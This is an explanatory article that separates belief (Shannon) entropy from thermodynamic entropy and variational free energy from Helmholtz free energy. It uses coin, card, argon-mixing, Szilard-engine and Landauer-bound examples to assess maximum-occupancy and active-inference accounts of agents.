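# Entropy in beliefs and entropy in physical systems, in maximum-entropy and free-energy accounts of agents

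## What are the two entropies, and what is a free energy?

Entropy is the name of both a physical quantity and a mathematical one. Physicists introduced the word in the nineteenth century for a property of matter that they could measure through heat and temperature. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon used it for the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Researchers who build mathematical theories of behaviour now model an agent (an animal, a robot or a simulated creature that takes in observations and chooses actions) as a system that changes some entropy, but they seem to disagree on whether the agent raises or lowers it.

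In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) proposed that an agent acts to make its future paths through actions and states as varied as possible, rather than to maximize reward. They measure this variety by entropy and call the idea the maximum occupancy principle. Under this principle, food matters to an agent only because starving would leave it unable to move.

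In active inference, by contrast, an agent acts to keep its observations unsurprising by minimising a quantity that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work gave rise to the approach, calls free energy. Yet its proponents also use it to explain curiosity and even why agents keep their options open. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses a claim from that literature that empowerment is a special case of active inference. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes.

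The clash looks even sharper in the formulas. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated both kinds of agent in a five-by-five grid where two opposite corners may or may not contain food. At each step, the occupancy agent is rewarded with the negative logarithm of the probability with which it chose its action, so it does better when its actions are hard to predict. The active-inference agent is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability that its preferences give to a state, so the penalty is larger for less probable states. The occupancy agents travelled back and forth between the corners, while the active-inference agents mostly stayed near one of them. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one small simulated world and Moreno-Bote helped devise the occupancy principle, but the result makes it hard to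 believe that the two theories are the same one in different notation.

Every entropy belongs to a probability distribution. An agent has several distributions, including one over the state of the world, one over what it will observe, and one over what to do, and the matter in its body has another. Maximum-entropy and free-energy accounts would contradict each other if one raised the same entropy that the other lowered, but they may refer to different entropies.

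### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

If a model gives an event probability $p$, the event's surprisal is $-\log p$. Surprisal is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ falls. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base two and in nats if the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Baez (2024), in a short course on entropy, sets some puzzles about a trick coin. Suppose the coin always lands heads, and someone flips it five times. An onlooker who knows the trick assigns five heads a probability of 1, so the surprisal is zero. An onlooker who thinks the coin is fair assigns that result a probability of 1/32, so the surprisal is 5 bits. For someone who knows that the coin always shows the same face, but not which one, the surprisal is 1 bit, all of it from the first flip. The coin and the flips are the same in all three cases, so surprisal depends on the onlooker's model as well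 as the event.

Shannon entropy is average surprisal, where the events occur as often as the distribution itself implies:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and the trick coin has none for someone who knows the trick. With $K$ possible outcomes, the entropy lies between 0 and $\log K$, reaching the maximum when all outcomes are equally probable. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) therefore treats entropy as a measure of how flat a distribution is.

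Often the events come from one distribution, $q$, while the model that scores them uses another, $p$. The average surprisal is then the cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

Say a gambler believes the bent coin to be fair. Heads and tails each cost him 1 bit, so his cross-entropy is 1 bit per flip, against the 0.47 bits that he would face if he knew the coin. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the price of his mistake, and it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$:

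$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the distributions generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the coin is fair and the gambler believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the cross-entropy is 1.74 bits and the divergence is 0.74 bits.

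Nothing so far has involved matter, energy or temperature. The same formula gives the Shannon entropy of coin flips, sentences, card games or an agent's plans.

### Heat, temperature and a deck of cards

Rudolf Clausius put forward the physical concept in 1865. When heat $Q$ flows into a body reversibly (slowly enough that a tiny change in conditions could send it back) at an absolute temperature $T$, the thermodynamic entropy of the body rises by

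$$\Delta S = \frac{Q_{\mathrm{rev}}}{T}$$

Three hundred joules of heat that enter a large tank of water at 300 kelvin raise its entropy by 1 joule per kelvin. No probability appears anywhere in this definition. Probabilities came in with statistical mechanics, in which a body has an enormous number of microstates, each a complete specification of what all its molecules are doing. Gibbs wrote the entropy as

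$$S = -k_B \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of microstate $i$ and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. If $W$ microstates are all equally probable, this reduces to Boltzmann's formula $S = k_B \ln W$.

Apart from the constant, this is Shannon's formula. *Measuring the entropy of a neuron cell from its membrane current signal* (2025) uses a single expression for both, with a factor $k$ that equals Boltzmann's constant in thermodynamics and 1 in information theory. One can therefore convert between the units, and Baez calculates that 1 joule per kelvin corresponds to about $1.04 \times 10^{23}$ bits. Hydrogen gas under standard conditions has an entropy of 130.68 joules per kelvin per mole, or about 23 bits per molecule.

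*Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms*, an article written for chemistry teachers, repeats the tale that John von Neumann advised Shannon to use the word "entropy" because nobody knows what it really is, which would give Shannon the advantage in any debate. The article blames that advice for decades of confusion, and its main example is a deck of cards.

A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, roughly $8 \times 10^{67}$. Suppose someone shuffles a deck thoroughly and lays it face down. For a player who hasn't looked at the cards, every order is equally probable, and the entropy of her distribution is $\log_2(52!)$, or 225.58 bits (Trefethen and Trefethen, 1998, *How many shuffles to randomize a deck of cards?*). For a second player, who has looked through the deck and remembers the order, the entropy is 0. Partial knowledge gives an entropy in between. Trefethen and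 Trefethen calculate that an observer who knew the original order and saw the deck go through a single riffle shuffle would have an uncertainty of 52 bits, rising to about 218 bits after five shuffles.

The thermodynamic entropy of the cards is the same for all three observers. It depends on the amount of card, its material and its temperature, and looking at the cards changes none of these. Shuffling doesn't change the entropy either, except briefly by warming the cards, which soon lose that heat to the room. The article quotes a test from the chemist K. G. Denbigh: to show that a process changes physical entropy, one must find a reversible heat effect or a change in the number of accessible energy states. Rearranging the cards produces neither. Shuffling does increase physical entropy in the muscles of the person doing it.

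The article also calls information entropy "strongly subjective" and thermodynamic entropy "strongly objective", but the deck example doesn't establish that much. Edwin Jaynes, whose argument LibreTexts summarises in an appendix on entropy, held that thermodynamic entropy is itself missing information about microstates. But a player who learns the order of the cards learns almost nothing about their molecules. Even if the order counted as part of the microstate, its 225.58 bits would convert to about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per kelvin, roughly the entropy of ten molecules of hydrogen.

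### Helmholtz free energy and variational free energy

A free energy is an energy minus some multiple of an entropy, and since there are two sorts of entropy there are two sorts of free energy. In thermodynamics the Helmholtz free energy is

$$F = U - TS$$

with $U$ for the internal energy of a system, $T$ for its temperature and $S$ for its thermodynamic entropy. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Free Energy Minimization*, trace the concept to Hermann von Helmholtz and Willard Gibbs in the 1870s and 1880s, who used it to measure how much work one can extract from a closed system at constant temperature. If all the molecules of a gas fly to the left, they can drive a turbine. If the same energy goes into random motion, some of it is out of reach. Take a mole of an ideal gas that doubles its volume at 300 kelvin. Its internal energy stays the same and its entropy rises by about 5.8 joules per kelvin,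 so its free energy falls by about 1,730 joules, and a piston can get no more work than that out of the expansion.

Variational free energy comes from statistics. Suppose a model assigns a joint probability $p(s,o)$ to hidden states $s$ and observations $o$. After an observation one would like to know the posterior, $p(s\mid o)$, but to compute it exactly one must sum over every hidden state, and in large problems nobody can. Instead one takes an adjustable distribution $q(s)$, which serves as the belief, and changes it so as to lower

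$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\ln p(s,o)\big] - H[q]$$

The first term has the name "expected energy" and the second is belief entropy. A rearrangement explains why this works:

$$F[q] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)$$

The divergence can't be negative, so $F$ is never less than the surprisal of the observation, and it equals the surprisal exactly when the belief is the correct posterior.

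In a simple example of this trade, a bag holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins. Someone draws a coin, flips it once and gets heads. The joint probability of "fair, and heads" is 1/4, which gives an energy of 2 bits, and that of "two-headed, and heads" is 1/2, which gives 1 bit. The total probability of heads was 3/4, so its surprisal is 0.415 bits. Three possible beliefs about the coin now have the following scores, in bits.

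| Belief that the coin has two heads | Expected energy | Belief entropy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no change of mind) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 (the correct posterior) | 1.333 | 0.918 | 0.415 |
| 1 (a leap to certainty) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The leap to certainty has the lowest energy of the three and still comes out worst, because it gives up all the entropy.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, write the common form of free energies as energy plus or minus a constant times entropy, and they hold that this shared form is the main reason for the shared name. The terms match exactly, with internal energy corresponding to the average of $-\ln p(s,o)$, thermodynamic entropy to belief entropy, and temperature to the number 1. But they refer to different things. Helmholtz free energy is measured in joules and describes a system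 of molecules. The two-headed coin has an "energy" of 1 bit because the model gives it a joint probability of one half. That energy can't do physical work, and it would be the same if the whole bag were imaginary.

The name reached statistics partly through Helmholtz's work on the senses. He proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference in which the perceiver matches sensations against an internal model. Gottwald and Braun point out that he never connected this with his thermodynamics. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel made the connection in the 1990s with a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. One pathway infers hidden causes from inputs, and another generates simulated inputs from causes. By treating negative log-probabilities as energies, they could describe learning as lowering a free energy. Friston brought the idea into neuroscience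 to explain how the cortex responds to stimuli, and later extended it to action. Kenny complains that Friston's early writings often conflate the two free energies and that this confused many readers.

### The free-energy principle and active inference

The joint distribution over coins and flips is a small generative model. We can use it to simulate draws from the bag or to infer from a flip which coin was drawn. In Friston's theory, an agent has a generative model of its world, in which the hidden states are the causes of its sensations. Perception is the process of adjusting $q(s)$ to minimize variational free energy.

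The free-energy principle extends this thought from brains to anything that lasts. In *The Free Energy Principle*, a proponent's summary, Ramstead (2024) says that a thing that exists will look to an outside observer as if it minimises surprisal, or the variational free energy that bounds surprisal from above. A "thing" here is a set of states with a boundary through which it interacts with everything else. For example, a fish keeps turning up in conditions typical of fish, and one can describe this as avoiding states that would be surprising for a fish. Ramstead grants that nobody can falsify the principle, which he regards as mathematics. Experiments can test a particular generative model built with its help. So one can't predict from the principle alone whether a given animal will explore or stay put.

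Active inference is a modelling approach that fills in those details for agents that both perceive and act. It adds policies and prior preferences. A policy is a sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them. Prior preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent expects, and so acts, to bring about. Preferred outcomes are therefore unsurprising by definition. For blood sugar, the distribution would put nearly all its weight on the healthy range. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid world, the preferences gave equal probability to every position and energy level, except for a low probability on having no energy left. Hunger and injury can count as surprising in this literature, even when the animal knows it is starving or hurt.

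An agent can't compute the variational free energy of observations it hasn't made yet, so it scores each policy by its expected free energy and gives higher probability to policies with lower scores. Expected free energy is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the prior preferences, plus how ambiguous the observations are likely to be about the hidden states. The KL divergence depends partly on the entropy of the predicted outcomes.

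Critics have focused on the step from perception to action. Gottwald and Braun object that, in the most common version of active inference, perception and action minimise two different functions, and that this split is a design choice that doesn't follow from variational inference. Kenny keeps active inference but drops both the free-energy principle and expected free energy, and has the agent minimise a single KL divergence for perception and action alike. Whoever is right, anyone who uses "agents minimise free energy" to predict what an agent will choose has to specify which free energy they mean, because different ones bound surprisal and rank policies.

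We also need to distinguish between entropies. On average, the occupancy agent in the grid world accumulates the entropy of its own action choices over future steps, with later steps counting for less. Its uncertainty about the food is a different entropy, and so is the thermodynamic entropy of the computer running the simulation, which would be measured with a calorimeter.

| Entropy | Distribution it belongs to | What that distribution is about | Unit |
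|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic entropy | Probabilities $p_i$ of microstates | The molecules of a gas, a card or a body | Joules per kelvin |
| Belief entropy | The agent's belief $q(s)$ | Hidden states of the world, such as whether a corner holds food | Bits or nats |
| Outcome entropy | The agent's prediction $q(o\mid\pi)$ under a policy $\pi$ | What it will observe if it follows that policy | Bits or nats |
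| Policy entropy | The agent's distribution $q(\pi)$ over policies, or over single actions | What it might do | Bits or nats |

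## How are entropy in physics and entropy in beliefs connected?

Thermodynamic entropy and belief entropy share a formula, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that a body's thermodynamic entropy is itself a Shannon entropy. It is the entropy of the probability distribution over microstates that an experimenter should adopt when she knows only a few large-scale quantities, such as the body's temperature, pressure and volume. If he is right, thermodynamic entropy depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the body.

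Jaynes first argued in 1957 that entropy in physics and entropy in beliefs are connected. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, writes that Jaynes's paper traced the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs and the entropy of Shannon to the same logic, so that statistical mechanics could be read as a kind of statistical inference. Jaynes used the maximum-entropy principle, which is to adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts. When only a body's average energy is known, this principle yields the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a microstate falls exponentially with its energy. Physicists use this distribution for bodies in thermal equilibrium.

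Most distributions over microstates don't have the thermodynamic entropy as their Shannon entropy, though. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, compared the Gibbs entropy of a distribution with the entropy that an experimenter works out from heat and temperature. For every distribution with the right average energy,

$$S_{\text{Gibbs}} \le S_{\text{experimental}}$$

and the two are equal only for the Boltzmann distribution. Someone who knew more about the molecules than the usual measurements reveal would have a distribution with a lower entropy than the figure in the engineer's steam tables.

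Jaynes used this inequality to give a very short proof of the second law of thermodynamics for a body that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. Suppose a gas starts in equilibrium, so that its two entropies are equal, and someone moves a piston. The laws of motion take each possible microstate to exactly one later microstate, so the Gibbs entropy stays constant. Once the gas has settled, the experimenter measures it again. As long as the old distribution still predicts the right energy, the new experimental entropy can't be less than the Gibbs entropy, which still equals the initial experimental entropy. So the experimental entropy can't have fallen. If it has risen, the new description leaves out details of the gas's history that the old distribution contained.

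Jaynes concluded that a physical object has no single entropy. In one set of experiments on a crystal of Rochelle salt, a physicist controls its temperature and pressure. In another, she controls its temperature, its strain in a certain direction and its electric polarization. The entropy is a function of different variables in each case, and Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without first naming the variables. He also gave two readings of the number of microstates $W$ in Boltzmann's formula. In the first, $W$ measures how ignorant the experimenter is of the microstate. In the second, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, it measures how little control she has over the microstate, because each repetition of the experiment starts from a different one within the same range.

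### The case for an objective entropy

Many physicists and chemists regard thermodynamic entropy as a property of the physical system itself, mainly because a gram of ice takes the same heat to melt no matter who is watching. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) develops this view with Boltzmann's entropy, $k_B \ln W$, where $W$ counts the microstates that look the same on a large scale as the actual one. A single body is always in some microstate, so it has a Boltzmann entropy whatever anyone believes about it. For a large body in equilibrium, Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's agree almost exactly. Away from equilibrium they can differ, and the paper argues that Boltzmann's is then the one that matches thermodynamic entropy and the second law. The web article *Entropy and knowledge* likewise rejects the idea that only a collection of similarly prepared systems,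 not a single system, can have entropy.

A gas expanding into the empty half of its box illustrates the disagreement. If an observer carries her original distribution forward by the exact laws of motion, the distribution's Gibbs entropy stays constant, while the gas's Boltzmann and thermodynamic entropies rise. This is a good reason not to equate the entropy of the gas with the entropy of whatever distribution an observer happens to hold. It is a weaker objection to Jaynes, whose inequality already allows for the difference. Boltzmann's formula also depends on a choice of description, because someone has to decide which quantities determine whether microstates look the same.

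### Two kinds of argon

The mixing of two gases tests both views. A partition divides a box into equal halves, each holding half a mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases spread through the whole box. If the gases are different, the entropy rises by $nR\ln 2$, where $n$ is the total number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant. For the one mole here, the rise is 5.76 joules per kelvin. If the gases are the same, the entropy doesn't rise. The size of the rise doesn't depend on how different the gases are, so it seems to drop abruptly to zero when they become identical. Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox.

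Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, explains the paradox with an imagined example. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which no present-day chemist can tell apart. In the next century someone discovers whifnium, an element that lets A2 through but blocks A1, and then whafnium, which does the reverse. An ignorant observer, who knows only of argon, and an informed one, who knows of both kinds, watch A1 and A2 mix at 300 kelvin. At first the gases simply diffuse into each other.

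Then the informed observer repeats the mixing with two pistons, one made of whifnium and the other of whafnium. A2 passes freely through the whifnium piston, so only A1 pushes on it, and the piston delivers 864 joules of work as A1 expands from half the box to all of it. The whafnium piston delivers the same amount from A2. The total, 1,729 joules, equals the temperature times the entropy of mixing. An equal amount of heat flows in from the surroundings, which either observer could measure with a calorimeter.

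| | Gases mix freely | Gases mix by pushing pistons |
|---|---|---|
| Heat taken from the surroundings | 0 | 1,729 J |
| Entropy change of the surroundings | 0 | −5.76 J/K |
| Entropy change of the argon, ignorant observer | 0 | 0 |
| Total entropy change, ignorant observer | 0 | −5.76 J/K |
| Entropy change of the argon, informed observer | +5.76 J/K | +5.76 J/K |
| Total entropy change, informed observer | +5.76 J/K | 0 |

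When the pistons are used, the ignorant observer sees heat turn entirely into work while the argon ends up as it began, an apparent violation of the second law, but the informed observer sees an ordinary reversible process.

The calorimeter reading is the same for both observers, as a believer in objective entropy would expect. Such a believer could also argue that the ignorant observer has the wrong entropy, because A1 and A2 were different gases all along. Jaynes replied that a third observer may know that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, and can trick the informed observer just as she tricked the ignorant one, and so on without end. Anyone who has no whifnium can still treat argon as one gas and will predict every measurement correctly.

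That answer is persuasive, but it doesn't make entropy a matter of opinion, because the entropy of mixing depends on which differences between atoms the apparatus can exploit. A chemist who wrongly believes that a pure gas comes in two kinds will get no work out of it, whatever pistons he builds. And if someone left the right pistons in the box by accident, they would move and draw in heat even if nobody there knew anything about argon. Jaynes himself compared this to fishing, where the number of fish an angler catches is an objective fact even though it depends on what he knows about fish.

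McGlynn (2025) still judges his treatment logically consistent and useful to teachers. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) treats the Gibbs entropy as a Shannon entropy that measures ignorance rather than disorder, and uses it to relate information to the work that can be extracted from mixing gases. However, Physics World's *Quantum mechanics gives new insights into the Gibbs paradox* reports a quantum analysis in which even an observer who can't tell the gases apart can extract work, which she couldn't do in the classical case. So the amount of work an observer loses through ignorance depends on the physics of the gas as well as on the observer.

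### How big is a bit?

Before the mixing, the informed observer could tell which kind an atom was from which half of the box it was in. Afterwards she can't, so she has lost one bit of information per atom. One bit corresponds to a thermodynamic entropy of $k_B \ln 2$, or $9.57 \times 10^{-24}$ joules per kelvin, and one bit for each atom in a mole adds up to the 5.76 joules per kelvin.

Melting a gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes 334 joules and raises its entropy by about 1.22 joules per kelvin. That is $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ bits, or nearly four bits per water molecule. A one-terabyte disk holds $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so storing that many would take about sixteen billion disks. These bits are about the positions and motions of the water molecules. Someone watching the ice melt has no beliefs about those, and her belief entropy, which is over hidden states such as whether her drink is cold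 yet, may change by one bit or not at all.

### Szilard's one-molecule engine

With argon, a single cheap fact (which bottle held which kind) gave the informed observer a hold on every atom at once. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that reduces the connection between knowledge and work to one molecule and one bit. It works in a cycle:

1. A box with walls at temperature $T$ contains one molecule. The operator slides a thin partition into the middle, which traps the molecule on one side.
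2. She checks which side the molecule is on, and records "left" or "right".
3. She places a piston against the partition from the empty side, attaches a weight to it, and takes the partition away.
4. The molecule strikes the piston again and again and drives it to the far wall, which lifts the weight. The energy that the molecule loses to the piston comes back to it as heat from the walls.

Averaged over many impacts, a single molecule in a volume $V$ exerts a pressure of $k_BT/V$. As its space grows from half the box to the whole box, it does an amount of work

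$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{k_B T}{V'}\,dV' = k_B T \ln 2$$

which is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 kelvin. If the operator skipped the second step, she would place the piston on the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average.

At the end of the cycle, the molecule can move through the whole box again, the weight is higher and the walls have lost $k_B \ln 2$ of entropy. The operator also has a record of her measurement. If the record made no difference, she could repeat the cycle forever and run machinery on the heat of the room, contrary to the second law. Szilard argued that the measurement must produce at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Rolf Landauer of IBM, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), instead tied entropy production to the clearing of memory. In 1982 his colleague Charles Bennett argued that the operator could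 in principle take her measurement without producing any entropy, but that she must produce it when she erases the record to make room for the next one.

### Landauer's bound and its tests

A memory that stores one bit needs two distinguishable physical states. To erase it, one has to bring it into a standard state, say "left", whichever state it was in. If both states were equally probable, the entropy of the memory falls by $k_B \ln 2$. Under the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much, so the memory must give off at least

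$$Q = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat on average. At 300 kelvin this is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, exactly what Szilard's operator gained from her molecule, so at best she breaks even.

The bound depends on the probabilities of the memory's states. For a memory that is in "left" nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the minimum heat falls in proportion. If a second record shows which state the bit is in, one can use it to choose the operation that returns the bit to "left", and the minimum falls to zero. Shannon entropy directly sets an amount of heat here because the distribution is over the physical states of a memory.

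Experiments took half a century to reach such small quantities of heat. Antoine Bérut and colleagues, in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), used a glass bead about two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser held it in one of two neighbouring traps, which served as the bit's "left" and "right" states. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. Fast erasures gave off several times the minimum heat. As the researchers slowed the cycle to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards $k_BT\ln 2$ and levelled off there.

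Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured the limit more precisely in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). Extrapolated to very slow erasure, the average work was $0.71 \pm 0.03$ in units of $k_BT$, compared with the predicted $\ln 2$, or 0.69. As a control, they moved the particle in a similar way without merging the two states, which could be done with almost no work. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the bound, which applies only to the average. Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested the principle in magnetic memory in 2016 and measured an energy loss of roughly $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, within two standard deviations of the minimum.

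These experiments confirm the bound for single bits in very slow and carefully controlled devices. The bound is tiny compared with the energy an animal uses. A player who has memorised a shuffled deck holds 225.58 bits, and erasing them from an ideal memory at 300 kelvin would take at least $6.5 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, about the energy of two photons of orange light. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts. Even if every neuron erased a thousand bits a second, Landauer's minimum at body temperature would be a quarter of a microwatt, or one eighty-millionth of what the brain uses, so we can't infer a brain's energy use from the number of bits it processes.

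### KL divergence as lost work

The operator's knowledge of Szilard's molecule lets her extract work because it makes her distribution (certainly on the left) differ from the equilibrium distribution (equally likely on either side). The same holds for any body in surroundings at a fixed temperature. Kenny derives this in units where $k_BT = 1$, and the derivation below restores the constants.

Let $E(x)$ be the energy of microstate $x$. At equilibrium the microstates have the Boltzmann distribution

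$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-E(x)/k_BT}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose the body is out of equilibrium, with its microstates distributed according to $q$. Its Helmholtz free energy is then

$$F[q] = \sum_x q(x)E(x) + k_BT\sum_x q(x)\ln q(x)$$

From the Boltzmann distribution, $E(x) = -k_BT\ln p(x) - k_BT\ln Z$. If we put this into the formula for $F[q]$, the two logarithms combine into a divergence:

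$$F[q] = k_BT\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) - k_BT\ln Z$$

When $q = p$ the divergence is zero, so the last term is the equilibrium free energy $F[p]$. Therefore

$$F[q] - F[p] = k_BT\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

For a molecule that is certainly on the left, the divergence is $\ln 2$ and the formula gives Szilard's $k_BT\ln 2$. If the molecule is on the left with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits, the same amount the gambler lost per flip by treating a bent coin as fair. At 300 kelvin, this divergence allows at most $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$ joules of work to be extracted from the molecule.

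Kenny describes this quantity, a little loosely, as the extra free energy that the body dissipates as heat on its way to equilibrium. If the operator pulls out the partition and lets the molecule move freely, the molecule's energy doesn't change and no heat has to flow, but she loses the chance to get work from it. The loss appears as heat if she first extracts the work and then wastes it, for instance by letting the weight rub against a wall.

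This link is firmer than a shared formula, because here the KL divergence multiplied by $k_BT$ is an energy in joules. The derivation requires $q$ to be the distribution of the body's own microstates and $p$ to be their equilibrium distribution. An agent's beliefs about the weather do not automatically meet either condition.

### Does a simple explanation save energy?

Some writers on the free-energy principle have tried to carry the link over to beliefs, by way of one part of variational free energy. One can split that quantity into two terms:

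$$F[q] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(o\mid s)\big]$$

The divergence of the belief from the prior is called "complexity". The other term is the average error with which the belief accounts for the observation, though the literature, a little confusingly, calls it "accuracy". For the bag of fair and two-headed coins, after a flip lands heads, the terms are as follows, in bits.

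| Belief that the coin has two heads | Complexity | Average error | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no change of mind) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 (the correct posterior) | 0.082 | 0.333 | 0.415 |
| 1 (a leap to certainty) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013), Biswa Sengupta, Martin Stemmler and Karl Friston linked variational and Helmholtz free energy through what they called a complexity minimisation lemma. According to the lemma, complexity and the brain's Helmholtz free energy reach their minimum together, so a brain that explains its sensations with the least change to its prior beliefs would also use energy sparingly.

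By the derivation above, this would be true if the belief $q(s)$ were also the distribution of the brain's own microstates, and the prior $p(s)$ were also their equilibrium distribution. The Helmholtz free energy would then equal a constant plus $k_BT$ times the complexity, and both would be lowest when the belief equals the prior. But as the table shows, someone with that belief has learned nothing from the flip. Variational free energy is lowest at the correct posterior, where complexity is above zero. So even on these assumptions, an agent that minimises variational free energy also minimises the Helmholtz free energy only when it has no evidence to take into account.

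In a section he labels speculative, Kenny considers a stronger match. He supposes that the outside world fixes the microstates of a brain's sensory neurons. If the equilibrium distribution of all the brain's microstates is also the brain's generative model, the whole variational free energy, errors included, equals the excess thermodynamic free energy in units of $k_BT$. Both fall as the remaining microstates relax, and Kenny remarks that the second law then requires this minimisation.

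One could build a device for which this holds. It would have three states, standing for "two-headed, heads", "fair, heads" and "fair, tails", and at 300 kelvin the energy of the two-headed state would be $k_BT\ln 2$ lower than that of the other two. The device would spend half its time in the two-headed state and a quarter in each of the others, just as in the model of the bag. If someone then blocked "tails", it would spend two-thirds of its time in the two-headed state, which is the correct posterior. Blocking "tails" would also raise the device's free energy by $1.2 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which is $k_BT$ times the surprisal of heads in nats.

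However, the device works only at its design temperature. At 600 kelvin it would settle at 59 per cent rather than 67, and its "belief" would be wrong. An ordinary computer gets two-thirds at any temperature at which it runs, because it stores the number as a pattern of charges. It would store one-half as a different pattern, and there is no reason to expect the charges to have more thermodynamic entropy when the number represents a more uncertain belief. Whether neurons are more like the three-state device or the computer depends on how brains encode probabilities, which the shared formula does not determine.

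The equilibrium assumption is even harder to defend for a living brain, because tissue in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. A brain in a dark, silent room still burns glucose to stay far from equilibrium, so the state it settles into without sensory input doesn't have the Boltzmann distribution that the derivation requires.

Kenny charges in a single sentence that Friston's early writings conflate the two free energies, and he names no particular paper, so the charge is weak evidence on its own about what Friston wrote. Kenny also finds the analogies with statistical mechanics worth pursuing. The 2013 lemma, at least, is an explicit argument for a connection, with premises that one can accept or reject. The charge is fairer as a warning to readers, because anyone who infers from "the brain lowers its variational free energy" that "the brain lowers its thermodynamic free energy"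 has assumed that the brain's beliefs and its molecules have the same distribution.

### The physical cost of a change of belief

An agent has to store its beliefs in some physical memory, and Landauer's bound applies to that memory. With unlimited blank storage, the agent could in principle record each new belief beside the old one without having to give off any minimum amount of heat. An agent with finite memory eventually has to overwrite something, which gives off at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat for each bit of entropy it removes from the memory. This holds whether the new belief is more or less certain than the old one, because the bound depends on the memory's states and not on what they represent.

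Belief entropy and thermodynamic entropy need not rise or fall together. When a gram of water freezes in a closed freezer, its thermodynamic entropy falls by 1.22 joules per kelvin, but nobody's beliefs need to change. When Szilard's operator looks at her molecule, her belief entropy falls by one bit, though she may not have warmed or cooled anything. A player who looks through a shuffled deck reduces her belief entropy about the order of the cards to zero, while her brain gives off about 20 joules of heat every second. Her brain would give off about as much heat if she were forgetting the order.

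## Which entropies rise and which fall when an agent minimises free energy?

An agent that minimises variational free energy can raise some entropies while lowering others. One of Friston's lecture slides in *The Bayesian brain, free energy and psychopathology* has both the labels "Maximum entropy principle" and "Minimum entropy principle". The two principles apply to different distributions, the first to the agent's beliefs about the world after an observation and the second to its sensations over a long time.

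### One quantity, split in two ways

Both forms of variational free energy, energy minus belief entropy and surprisal plus divergence, come from a single sum:

$$F[q] = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)}$$

If we split the logarithm of the fraction, we get expected energy minus belief entropy. For the other split, we first replace $p(s,o)$ with $p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$. The factor $p(o)$ is the same for every hidden state and the beliefs sum to 1, so the surprisal, $-\ln p(o)$, comes out of the sum and leaves the KL divergence of the belief from the true posterior. *Mutual-Information-Dependent Nonlinear Threshold Response Model Linked to the Free Energy Principle* (2026) gives a short proof that this divergence can't be negative, using the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$ for any positive $u$. If we set $u = p(s\mid o)/q(s)$, multiply by $-q(s)$ and sum over hidden states, the divergence is at least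 $\sum_s [q(s) - p(s\mid o)]$, which is zero.

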